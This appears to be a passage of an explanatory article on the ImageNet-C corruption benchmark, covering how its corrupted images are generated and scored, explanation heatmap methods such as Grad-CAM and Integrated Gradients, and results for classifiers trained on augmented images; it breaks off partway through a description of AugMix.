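# ImageNet-C and the robustness of explanation heatmaps under common image corruptions

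## What are a common corruption and an explanation heatmap?

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a test set of ordinary photographs degraded by computer with common corruptions such as noise, blur, weather effects and digital artefacts. Researchers use it to measure how much accuracy an image classifier, a program that names the object in a photograph, loses when its pictures are imperfect. An explanation heatmap gives scores to the regions of an image, meant to show how much each region contributed to the classifier's answer. People use heatmaps to check whether the answer rests on the object or on something incidental, such as the background. The papers that introduced the main heatmap methods, between 2013 and 2017, demonstrated them mostly on clean photographs, and the ImageNet-C paper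 measured predictions, not explanations.

### ImageNet and the image classifier

ImageNet is a collection of photographs sorted by the noun that describes them. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) counted 14,197,122 labelled images in 21,841 categories in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. Most work on classifiers uses a subset chosen by the organisers of a yearly competition. Since 2012 this subset has had the same 1,000 categories, or classes, with 1,281,167 images for training, 50,000 for validation (50 per class) and 100,000 for testing. ImageNet-C consists of degraded copies of the validation images.

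Paid workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk voted on whether each picture showed a given object. When Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images by hand, they found only five labeling errors. But each image has only one label, even if it shows several objects, and some classes are very narrow. There are 120 dog breeds, for example, so a classifier can fail by confusing one breed of terrier with another.

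A modern classifier is a neural network, a stack of layers in which each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a simple non-linear function. Training adjusts the weights. Most networks in this literature are convolutional, meaning their layers slide small filters across the image, so the intermediate results keep its spatial layout. The last layer produces a score $S_c$ for every class $c$. The softmax formula, $P_c = \exp S_c / \sum_j \exp S_j$, turns the 1,000 scores into probabilities, and the class with the highest probability is the prediction.

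Top-1 error is the share of images for which that first choice is wrong. The competition used top-5 error, a more lenient measure that counts an answer as wrong only if the correct label is not among the five highest-scoring classes. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) reported 39.7% top-1 error but only 17.7% top-5 error for the same network on the same images. According to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the winning top-5 error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, well below the roughly 5% error of a trained human, at which point the organisers retired the classification contest.

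ImageNet-C uses top-1 error, the percentage of images for which a model's top prediction is wrong. When the benchmark appeared, classifiers still made many errors on clean photographs. Hendrycks and Dietterich measured an error of 43.5% for AlexNet, which won the ImageNet competition in 2012, and 23.9% for ResNet-50, a 50-layer member of the family that won in 2015.

### Common corruptions and adversarial changes

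A corruption is a change to an image that leaves the correct label as it was and that nobody designed to fool a particular model. Hendrycks and Dietterich call a corruption common if it turns up frequently in real pictures: grainy noise in low light, blur from a moving camera, fog, frost on a lens, the blocky traces of JPEG compression. They define the corruption robustness of a classifier $f$ as

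$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\big[\,P_{(x,y)\sim D}\,(f(c(x)) = y)\,\big]$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its correct label, $D$ the source of the images and $c$ a corruption from a set $C$. The formula gives how often the classifier is still right after the images are damaged with one corruption, averaged over corruptions according to how often each occurs in the world. Nobody has good figures for those frequencies, and ImageNet-C gives its 15 types equal weight.

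The word "robustness" has a rival meaning, which dominated research when ImageNet-C appeared. An adversarial example is an image with a tiny change that someone has computed in order to make one particular network fail. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, changed the answer of an ImageNet classifier by shifting each pixel value by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can store. No human eye could detect the difference. Hendrycks and Dietterich write adversarial robustness as

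$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p < b}\, P_{(x,y)\sim D}\,(f(x+\delta) = y)$$

where $\delta$ is the change and $b$ a small limit on its size. Taken literally, this applies one and the same $\delta$ to every image. The formulation of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, is closer to what attackers do: it places the search for the worst change inside the average, so that every image gets a $\delta$ of its own.

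Corruption robustness concerns the average case and adversarial robustness the worst case, and the gap between them can be large. Take a unit that computes a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, with weights of average size $m$. An attacker who shifts each value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign moves the sum by $\varepsilon m n$, as Goodfellow and colleagues point out. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel, so their expected effect is zero and, if the weights are equal in size, their typical effect is only $\varepsilon m \sqrt{n}$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values, so the attacker's change moves the sum nearly 390 times as far as a typical random one.

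The same gap appears in training. Goodfellow and colleagues found that an ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial images of handwritten digits. Training on adversarial examples cut the figure to 17.9%, while training on images with random noise of the same maximum size left it at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise.

A network with low worst-case loss may still fail on fog and blur. Mądry and colleagues stress that low worst-case loss comes with a guarantee, but the guarantee covers only the changes in the allowed set, and a dense fog moves pixels far outside it. Average accuracy comes with no guarantee. For example, a classifier that is right 90% of the time on fourteen corruptions and 10% of the time on the fifteenth still averages about 85%.

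### Five ways to make a heatmap

An attribution method takes a trained classifier, an image and a class, usually the predicted one, and returns a score for every pixel or region. The five widely used families of methods compute quite different things.

The simplest explanation heatmap uses plain gradients. Simonyan and colleagues began with a linear model, in which the score for class $c$ is $S_c(I) = w_c^T I + b_c$ and the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near a given image $I_0$, with weights equal to the derivatives $\partial S_c / \partial I$ at $I_0$. The heatmap value at each pixel is the largest absolute derivative across the three colour channels. One backward pass produces the whole map. Simonyan and colleagues used the raw class score for a related visualisation, because a softmax probability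 can also rise when the scores of other classes fall. A gradient map measures sensitivity, so its highest values mark the pixels where a small change would affect the score most.

Sensitivity is not the same as contribution, and Integrated Gradients is an attempt to close the gap. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the toy function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. The function climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although $x$ is the only reason that the output is 1. Their method therefore adds up gradients along a straight path from a baseline image $x'$, normally all black, to the real image $x$:

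$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the toy case, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 along half the path and the input changes by 2, so the score is 1, as it should be. In general, the scores of all pixels add up to the difference between the network's output for the image and its output for the baseline. Using 20 to 300 steps along the path usually approximates the integral to within 5%. The choice of baseline matters because, with a black baseline, the factor $x_i - x'_i$ is zero for a black pixel, so that pixel scores zero however much the network relies on it.

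Grad-CAM, probably the best known of the five, leaves the pixels alone and works on the last convolutional layer. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, chose that layer because its units respond to things like object parts and still keep their positions in the image. The layer's output is a stack of feature maps $A^k$, small grids that record how strongly filter $k$ responded at each position. Grad-CAM first gives each map a weight for class $c$, the average over all $Z$ grid cells of the gradient of the class score $y^c$:

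$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

It then adds up the weighted maps and keeps the positive part:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Selvaraju and colleagues discard the negative part because it probably belongs to other classes in the picture. Without that step, the maps located objects less well.

The resulting heatmap is a coarse grid, with 14 by 14 cells for AlexNet and for VGG, another early network, and only 7 by 7 for ResNet-50 with the usual input of 224 by 224 pixels. Software enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph by interpolating between neighbouring cells. With ResNet-50, the smooth blob over the dog's head comes from a grid of 49 numbers, each covering a block of 32 by 32 pixels.

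Averaging the gradients can also make Grad-CAM highlight regions that lower the class score, as Draelos and Carin (2020) show in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*. If a feature map has the value 2 in two cells, and the gradients there are 3 and −1, the average gradient is 1. Grad-CAM then highlights both cells equally, although activity in the second one lowers the class score. Their alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies each cell by its own gradient before adding up the maps, which gives 6 and −2. Draelos and Carin prove that both methods give the same map at the last convolutional layer for networks that end by averaging each feature map and feeding the averages to a single final layer. This applies to ResNet-50 but not to VGG.

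Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output and hands the class score back through the network, one layer at a time. In the basic rule of Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, a unit $k$ with relevance $R_k$ passes to each of its inputs $i$ the share

$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = R_k\,\frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

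where $a_i$ is the input's activation and $w_{ik}$ the weight of the connection. If a unit has relevance 6 and its two inputs contributed 4 and −1 to its sum, they receive 8 and −2. The total stays at 6, and it stays the same through every layer down to the pixels, where positive relevance counts as evidence for the class and negative relevance as evidence against it. This conservation does not fix the map, however, since many ways of dividing the score satisfy it. Binder, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers*, compare two. The epsilon rule adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by nearly zero, and the beta rule treats positive and negative contributions separately. The same network and image give visibly different heatmaps under different settings.

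LIME needs no access to the inside of the network. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, divide the image into patches of similar pixels, grey out random selections of patches, and record the classifier's output for each altered copy. They then fit a simple linear model that predicts the output from which patches are present, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The coefficients of that model form the heatmap. The method is slow, and one explanation for a large ImageNet network took about ten minutes in 2016. Ribeiro and colleagues also note that if a model labels every sepia-toned picture "retro", no selection of patches can explain the label, because the tone covers the whole image. This limit is relevant to corruptions because blur and noise usually cover the whole image too.

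### When the picture is damaged

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether heatmaps help people notice a classifier's flaws. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing the heatmaps, ten students trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterward, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The study was small and the model was deliberately flawed, but the heatmaps helped because they showed that the classifier had used the snow instead of the animal.

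When an image is damaged, it is harder to assume that a heatmap shows what the network relied on. Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim (2022), in *Debiased-CAM to mitigate image perturbations with faithful visual explanations of machine learning*, blurred a photograph of a man with a fish. The network still answered "Fish", but the Grad-CAM map for that answer moved from the fish to the man. At a blur setting of σ = 32, the answer changed to "Dog". The network may have relied on the man once the fish was blurred, in which case the new map was correct, or the blur may have disrupted the attribution method. Whether a map changes is therefore not enough to tell whether it is correct.

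If blur or noise makes a classifier fail on some images, can people still trust its heatmaps for those images, or for the images where its prediction stays the same?

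## How does ImageNet-C make and score its test images?

Hendrycks and Dietterich made ImageNet-C by running the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs through 15 programs, one for each type of corruption. Each program has five severity settings, which gives 75 corrupted copies of the validation set, or 3.75 million images. To test a classifier, a researcher runs it on these images and counts how often its predictions differ from the original labels. Because the set is fixed, researchers can't pick the corruptions that make their own method look good.

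### Fifteen ways to damage a photograph

The corruptions fall into four groups:

- Noise: Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise
- Blur: defocus blur, frosted glass blur, motion blur, zoom blur
- Weather: snow, frost, fog, brightness
- Digital: contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression

The public code shows what each program does to the pixels. The settings below come from the copy of this code in yamle, a Python library that adapts it to several image sizes and lists separate values for full-size images.

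Pixel values in the code run from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness). Gaussian noise adds an independent random number to each value, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 or 0.38 for severities 1 to 5. The code then clips the results to stay between 0 and 1. At severity 5, a typical change is more than a third of the full range.

Shot noise imitates the grain caused by light arriving in separate particles. For a pixel value $x$, the program draws a whole number from a Poisson distribution (the distribution of counts of independent events) with mean $cx$, then divides it by $c$. The constant $c$ falls from 60 at severity 1 to 3 at severity 5. With $c = 3$, the brightest possible pixel corresponds to three particles on average, so its final value depends heavily on chance. A black pixel has a mean of zero and stays black. Impulse noise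 sets between 3% and 27% of the values to 0 or 1, separately in each colour channel, which leaves coloured specks.

Defocus blur replaces each pixel with the average over a disc around it, whose radius is 3 pixels at severity 1 and 10 at severity 5. Glass blur blurs the image slightly, swaps pixels with random neighbours, and blurs it again. The maximum swap distance is 1 to 4 pixels, depending on severity. Zoom blur averages the image with enlarged copies of itself, up to 10% larger at severity 1 and about 30% larger at severity 5.

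Fog needs a cloud, and the diamond-square algorithm draws one:

1. Start from the corners of a large square, and give its centre the average of the four corner values plus a random offset.
2. Fill in the midpoint of each side in the same way, from the known points around it, which form a diamond.
3. Halve the spacing, shrink the random offsets, and repeat until every pixel has a value.

Large offsets at the start produce broad banks of fog, and small ones at the end produce wisps. Each image gets its own cloud. The program multiplies the cloud by a strength between 1.5 and 3, adds it to the photograph, and scales the sum back into the normal range. If the brightest value in the photograph is 1, the scaling reduces the photograph's own contrast to 40% of the original at severity 1 and to 25% at severity 5.

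The brightness corruption only brightens images, by 0.1 to 0.5. The contrast corruption only reduces contrast, and at severity 5 each pixel keeps 5% of its distance from the image's average colour. Of the remaining digital corruptions, pixelation at severity 5 shrinks a 224 by 224 pixel image to 56 by 56 and enlarges it again. JPEG compression saves the image at a quality setting that falls from 25 to 7 as severity increases, and elastic transformation stretches or squeezes small regions.

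### The extra JPEG compression

Hendrycks and Dietterich save every corrupted image as a lightly compressed JPEG file. An image with Gaussian noise therefore also has slight JPEG damage, which matters more than one might expect from light compression.

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) compares the released files with the same corruptions computed in memory, which reach the network without this last compression. An ordinary Inception v3 network correctly classified 40.3% of images with Gaussian noise in memory and 36.6% from the files. A second copy, trained on images with Gaussian noise, scored 67.5% in memory but only 40.3% from the files, so its lead over the ordinary network shrank from 27 points to less than 4. The paper attributes the difference to artefacts that compression adds to the noise. If so, the second network had learned to handle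 pure noise, and a barely visible change to that noise removed most of the benefit.

The ordinary network's accuracy on defocus blur also differed between the two versions, at 40.3% in memory and 31.1% from the files. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* therefore treats them as separate tests in its 2020 list of corruptions.

Researchers can easily make their own corrupted images with the package in PyPI's *ImageNet-C Corruption Functions*, which works on any picture of 224 by 224 pixels. But the project's instructions, reproduced in ecosyste.ms' *Corruption and Perturbation Robustness (ICLR 2019)*, strongly recommend the released files. Everyone who uses those files tests on identical images, whereas generating new ones introduces random differences.

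### What a model may train on

People can cope with a new kind of distortion, such as a new Instagram filter, without practice. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to measure the same ability in classifiers, so the test corruptions have to be new to the network. An earlier version of the paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2018), ruled out training on any of the 75 corruptions. The 2019 version only discourages such training and asks researchers to state clearly whether they did it. Researchers may train on other distortions, including uniform noise, and may crop and mirror training images as usual.

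The difference between allowed and discouraged training noise is small in some cases, because noises resemble one another. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* reports that training on Gaussian noise raised in-memory accuracy on impulse noise from 38.0% to 66.4%. Training on a permitted noise might help in the same way, but not necessarily. When Hendrycks and Dietterich briefly retrained a ResNet-50 to give similar outputs for clean images and copies with uniform noise, its overall ImageNet-C score got worse, and its results did not improve even on the noise corruptions.

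Researchers who tune a method also need damaged images to tune it on. For this purpose the benchmark has four validation corruptions, one per group, which stay out of the standard score:

- Speckle noise changes bright pixels more than dark ones.
- Gaussian blur replaces each pixel by a weighted average of its surroundings, in which nearer pixels count more.
- Spatter covers parts of the picture with water at severities 1 to 3 and with mud at severities 4 and 5.
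- Saturate drains the colour at severities 1 and 2 and exaggerates it at severities 3 to 5.

In the last two, a higher severity is partly a different kind of damage.

### From error rates to one score

Scoring begins with a classifier $f$ and its top-1 error on clean images, $E^f_{\text{clean}}$. The researcher then measures the top-1 error $E^f_{s,c}$ for every corruption $c$ at every severity $s$. Some corruptions are much harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich compare the errors with those of AlexNet, the 2012 network, on the same images. The corruption error is

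$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

A corruption error of 80% means the classifier makes four errors for every five of AlexNet's. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 corruption errors. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and a worse network can score more than 100%.

A low mCE can come from two sources, however. A network may resist corruption well, or it may simply be more accurate on all images, damaged or not. The relative corruption error is meant to separate them by counting only the rise in error from clean to corrupted images:

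$$\text{Relative CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E^f_{s,c} - E^f_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c} - E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\right)}$$

The paper prints this formula without the inner brackets, so it is unclear whether to subtract the clean error once or at each of the five severities. Subtracting at each severity is correct, because it gives the published 104% for ResNet-50 on Gaussian noise, whereas subtracting once would give about 83%. The relative mCE is the average of this value over the 15 corruptions.

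These are the published values for ResNet-50, in per cent, beside the AlexNet errors that serve as divisors:

| Corruption | AlexNet's error, averaged over severities | ResNet-50, corruption error | ResNet-50, relative corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 88.6 | 80 | 104 |
| Shot noise | 89.4 | 82 | 107 |
| Impulse noise | 92.3 | 83 | 107 |
| Defocus blur | 82.0 | 75 | 97 |
| Glass blur | 82.6 | 89 | 126 |
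| Motion blur | 78.6 | 78 | 107 |
| Zoom blur | 79.8 | 80 | 110 |
| Snow | 86.7 | 78 | 101 |
| Frost | 82.7 | 75 | 97 |
| Fog | 81.9 | 66 | 79 |
| Brightness | 56.5 | 57 | 62 |
| Contrast | 85.3 | 71 | 89 |
| Elastic transformation | 64.6 | 85 | 146 |
| Pixelation | 71.8 | 77 | 111 |
| JPEG compression | 60.7 | 77 | 132 |

The 15 corruption errors average 76.9%. The published mCE is 76.7%, and rounding the errors to whole numbers explains the gap. The relative corruption errors average 105.0%, as published.

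ResNet-50's mCE of 76.7% measures its errors relative to AlexNet's, not the share of images it gets wrong. Multiplying each corruption error by AlexNet's error on that corruption gives ResNet-50's actual error rates, which average about 61%.

The two scores can disagree, as in this simplified example with round figures close to the Gaussian noise row. Suppose AlexNet misclassifies 43.5% of clean images and 88.5% of corrupted ones, and a newer model misclassifies 23.9% and 70.8%. The newer model's corruption error is 70.8 / 88.5, or 80%, so it is clearly better than AlexNet on corrupted images. But corruption raises its error by 46.9 points and AlexNet's by 45.0, so its relative corruption error is 46.9 / 45.0, or 104%, which is slightly worse than AlexNet's.

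Whether the newer model is less robust than AlexNet depends on whether robustness is measured by subtracting accuracies or dividing them. Relative corruption error uses subtraction, while *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021) divides accuracy on corrupted images by accuracy on clean ones. In the example, AlexNet's accuracy falls from 56.5% to 11.5%, so it keeps 20% of its accuracy. The newer model's accuracy falls from 76.1% to 29.2%, so it keeps 38% and is nearly twice as robust by this measure. Subtraction favors AlexNet because it had less accuracy to lose. A relative corruption error slightly above 100% is therefore weak evidence that a model has become more fragile.

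### What dividing by AlexNet conceals

Dividing by AlexNet's error was meant to make corruptions comparable, but it also gives more weight to corruptions that AlexNet handles better. AlexNet errs on 56.5% of brightened images and 92.3% of images with impulse noise. Reducing another network's error by one percentage point on brightness therefore lowers its mCE 1.6 times as much as the same reduction on impulse noise.

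The relative score magnifies this. Brightness raises AlexNet's error by only 13 points and impulse noise by almost 49, so a point on brightness counts nearly four times as much as a point on impulse noise. A small divisor can also produce alarmingly high scores. SqueezeNet, a compact network, has a corruption error of 134% on JPEG compression but a relative corruption error of 229%, because JPEG compression raises AlexNet's error by only 17 points.

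Hendrycks and Dietterich write that any baseline can replace AlexNet, even an imaginary one that is always wrong, which makes the mCE a plain average error rate. *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random Lp-norm Corruptions* (2023) uses this always-wrong baseline and averages over 19 corruptions, including the four validation types, so its "mCE" is a different quantity from the standard one. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) reports both the plain average and the standard mCE. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) lists AlexNet's errors to six decimal places, which readers can use to convert between the two.

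Even with the same formula, scores from different papers may not match. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* notes that researchers have prepared the ImageNet-C images in slightly different ways. The leaderboard that ecosyste.ms reproduces gives 76.7% for the standard ResNet-50, but a note below it cites a paper whose own ResNet-50 baseline scored 80.6%, almost four points higher. A new method should therefore be compared with the baseline from its own paper.

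### What averaging over severities conceals

Averaging over the five severities can hide a real difference between models. The two Inception v3 networks in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* had these accuracies, in per cent, on the released files with reduced contrast:

| Severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.5 | 55.6 | 42.0 | 16.2 | 3.4 | 35.9 |
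| Training with Gaussian noise | 63.9 | 57.3 | 42.4 | 13.1 | 2.1 | 35.8 |

The averages are nearly equal, but the network trained with noise does better on mild corruption and worse on severe corruption, so it is the better choice for someone who expects only slightly faded images.

The steps between severities are also uneven. From severity 3 to 4, the ordinary network loses 26 points on contrast but about 1 point on fog, because the code keeps the fog at the same strength and changes only its texture.

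A given severity level does not mean the same thing for different corruptions. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (Zhang, Prasse and colleagues, 2026) measured how far the ImageNet-C files depart from the originals using the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is given in decibels and falls as the pixel differences grow. JPEG compression at severity 5 measured 24.7 decibels, about the same as Gaussian noise at severity 1 (24.5), while fog at severity 1 measured 14.4. Images with larger pixel differences are not always harder to classify. One of the paper's models, which bases its predictions on a list of visual concepts, was right on 70% of clean images, 24% of images with the strongest JPEG compression, 54% with the mildest Gaussian noise and 56% with the mildest fog.

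ImageNet-C's scoring relies on the original label still being correct after the image is corrupted, which is doubtful at severity 5, the highest level. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for steering image representations, leaves out severity 5 because the corruption often hides the object. An error on an unrecognisable image doesn't show a weakness in the classifier, yet severity 5 images make up a fifth of each corruption's score.

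ImageNet-C also has a gap at the mild end of corruption. In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) placed its images on a continuous scale from 0 for an intact picture to 1 for one with no visual information left, as estimated by a standard image-quality formula. They divided the scale into 40 steps and counted a step as covered if it contained at least 20 images. The five severities covered 59% of the scale for brightness, 44% for Gaussian noise and only 33% for motion blur and glass blur. For Gaussian noise, hardly any images lay in the milder half of the scale.

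This affected comparisons between models. Two versions of the NoisyMix network had nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise, but one was better when Shen and colleagues averaged over the whole scale. For another pair of networks, averaging reversed the order. Their scale covers only changes to pixel values, because the quality formula doesn't work for geometric distortions. It also gives every degree of damage equal weight, although real cameras presumably produce far more mild damage than severe.

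### Fifteen corruptions, fewer kinds of damage

The average over corruptions raises a similar problem, because some of the 15 corruptions are closely related. Laugros and colleagues trained one network on each corruption and tested whether it also did better on the others. Two corruptions overlap if training on each one helps with the other. Their overlap score is 1 for a corruption paired with itself and 0 if training on neither helps with the other. The three noises overlapped strongly, and all the corruptions that damage fine texture (noises, blurs, pixelation and JPEG compression) overlapped considerably.

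They then split the benchmark's 15 corruptions into two groups. The first held the eight with the most overlap (the noises, the blurs and pixelation), and the second held the other seven, including snow, fog, brightness and contrast. ANT, a ResNet-50 trained to resist corruption, had a mean corruption error 21 points lower than the standard network's in the first group and 5 points lower in the second. For AugMix, another such network, the reductions were 15 and 8 points. When the groups are weighted by size, ANT has the lower overall error, at about 64% against 66%, even though AugMix does better on the second group.

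Laugros and colleagues call the benchmark unbalanced for this reason, and argue that resisting several kinds of blur is worth no more than resisting changes in lighting. Whether they are right depends on the use, since four kinds of blur may be a fair share for a camera on a fast vehicle. Readers who want a different weighting from the mCE's can apply their own to the 15 separate values.

### ImageNet-P and unstable predictions

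ImageNet-C scores each answer against the correct label. The same paper introduced ImageNet-P, which measures whether an answer stays the same while a picture changes slightly. Hendrycks and Dietterich turn every validation image into a sequence of more than 30 frames for each of ten types of change. One type slides the picture sideways a pixel at a time, and others tilt it, brighten it or add faint noise.

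The flip probability is the share of steps at which the network's first choice changes. Let $d_{k,t}$ be 1 if the answer for frame $t$ of sequence $k$ differs from the answer for the frame before it, and 0 if the two agree. For $K$ sequences of $T$ frames each,

$$\text{flip probability} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{d_{k,2} + d_{k,3} + \dots + d_{k,T}}{T-1}$$

Each frame in the noise sequences has fresh noise rather than building on the previous frame, so it is always compared with the clean first frame. A model's flip rate is its flip probability divided by AlexNet's, and its mean flip rate is the average over the ten changes, which is 58.0% for ResNet-50.

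ResNet-18, a smaller network in the same family, changed its prediction at 15.6% of the steps in sequences that gradually rescale the image. This flip probability does not depend on the correct label, so a network that makes the same wrong prediction throughout scores zero.

Hendrycks and Dietterich argue that if small changes often alter a model's response, they could also misdirect procedures that adjust an image step by step, including some used to explain the model's decisions. They give this as a reason for measuring stability, and it bears on heatmaps, but they did not test it. It also applies less directly to Grad-CAM, which does not adjust the image step by step.

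## What has ImageNet-C shown about image classifiers?

The first ImageNet-C results showed that classifiers had become much more accurate on corrupted photographs since 2012, but corruption still lowered their accuracy by about as many percentage points as before. Researchers have since reduced the errors much further, mostly by changing what networks train on. The best models of 2025 correctly classify about four in five of the corrupted images, or more.

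### The 2019 results

Hendrycks and Dietterich tested networks trained only on clean images. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, the mean corruption error (mCE) fell from 100% to 76.7%, while the relative mCE, which measures only the rise in error from clean to corrupted images, rose from 100% to 105%.

AlexNet misclassifies about 79% of the corrupted images and ResNet-50 about 61%. Corruption adds 35 percentage points to AlexNet's error on clean images and 37 to ResNet-50's, so ResNet-50's entire advantage on corrupted images was already present on clean ones.

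Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness itself had barely changed, although ResNet-50 keeps about 51% of its clean accuracy on corrupted images, compared with about 37% for AlexNet.

Newer and larger networks in the same paper did better on both scores (all values in per cent):

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
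| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9 | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.9 | 66.4 | 84.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

A DenseNet passes each layer's output to many later layers, and a ResNeXt splits its layers into parallel branches. DenseNet-121 makes more errors than ResNet-50 on clean images but fewer on corrupted ones, so clean accuracy can't fully explain how well a network handles corruption. Hendrycks and Dietterich suggest that large networks of this kind are more stable when the input is poor because they hold more redundant representations, but they did not test this idea separately.

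Two other changes helped a little. A network that processes the picture at several scales at once had an mCE of 73.3%, with most of its advantage on noise. Evening out the local contrast of every image before classification and briefly retraining ResNet-50 on the results lowered its mCE to 74.5%.

### Which corruptions hurt most?

ResNet-50 misclassifies about 77% of images corrupted with impulse noise, the highest error rate for any corruption in ImageNet-C. The error rate is about 73% for glass blur and shot noise, and 71% for Gaussian noise. It is lowest for brightness changes, at 32%, followed by JPEG compression at 47%. This ranking depends partly on how strong the benchmark's designers made each corruption.

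The corruptions rank differently when ordered by how little ResNet-50 improves on AlexNet. ResNet-50 still does badly on glass blur, which has the highest corruption error at 89%, but elastic transformation is second at 85%. ResNet-50 misclassifies only about 55% of elastically transformed images, which is below its average, but AlexNet wasn't much worse at 65%. On fog, the error rate fell further, from 82% for AlexNet to 54% for ResNet-50.

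### Training on altered images

The obvious remedy is to train on damaged images, but networks tend to learn the particular damage they see. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, compared this remedy with several others. The table gives their results in per cent, with the corruption errors for three of the 15 corruptions:

| Network and training | Clean error | mCE | Gaussian noise | Glass blur | Fog |
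|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 23.9 | 76.7 | 80 | 89 | 66 |
| + speckle noise | 24.2 | 68.3 | 51 | 83 | 66 |
| + stylised images | 25.4 | 69.3 | 66 | 82 | 65 |
| + AugMix | 22.5 | 65.3 | 67 | 79 | 65 |
| + DeepAugment | 23.3 | 60.4 | 49 | 73 | 58 |
| + DeepAugment and AugMix | 24.2 | 53.6 | 46 | 64 | 54 |
| + adversarial training | 46.2 | 94.0 | 91 | 86 | 118 |
| + 10 times more labelled images | 22.4 | 65.8 | 61 | 84 | 61 |
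| ResNet-152, standard | 21.7 | 69.3 | 73 | 81 | 62 |
| ResNeXt-101, standard | 20.7 | 66.7 | 68 | 79 | 60 |
| + 1,000 times more labelled images | 17.8 | 51.7 | 49 | 72 | 42 |
| + DeepAugment and AugMix | 20.1 | 44.5 | 36 | 55 | 47 |

Training on speckle noise, a validation corruption, lowered the mCE by 8.4 points, and about three quarters of the reduction came from the three noise corruptions. Performance on fog didn't improve. A lower mCE can therefore mean that a network has learned to handle one kind of corruption.

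An adversarially trained network did worse than one with no special training. Its error on clean images was nearly twice as high, and it made more errors on fog than AlexNet did. Training against tiny worst-case changes did not protect it against fog, which is a large, smooth change to the image.

**Stylised images.** Robert Geirhos and colleagues had argued that ImageNet networks recognise objects largely by texture, such as fur or scales, whereas people rely on shape. To counter this, they repainted the training photographs in the style of various artworks. This replaces the texture but keeps the outlines, so texture no longer predicts the label. Noise and blur mostly destroy fine detail, so they should reduce accuracy less in a network that relies on outlines.

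Training ResNet-50 on both ordinary and stylised images lowered its mean corruption error (mCE) from 76.7% to 69.3%. The corruption error fell by 14 points for Gaussian noise but stayed at 80% for zoom blur.

**AugMix.** Hendrycks, Cubuk and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, wanted variety that a network could not memorise. Their method alters each training photograph as follows:

1. Pick three random chains of one to three simple operations, such as rotating the picture, shifting it or reducing its number of colour levels.
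2. Apply each chain to the photograph and average the three results with random weights.
3. Blend that average with the original photograph, again in a random proportion.
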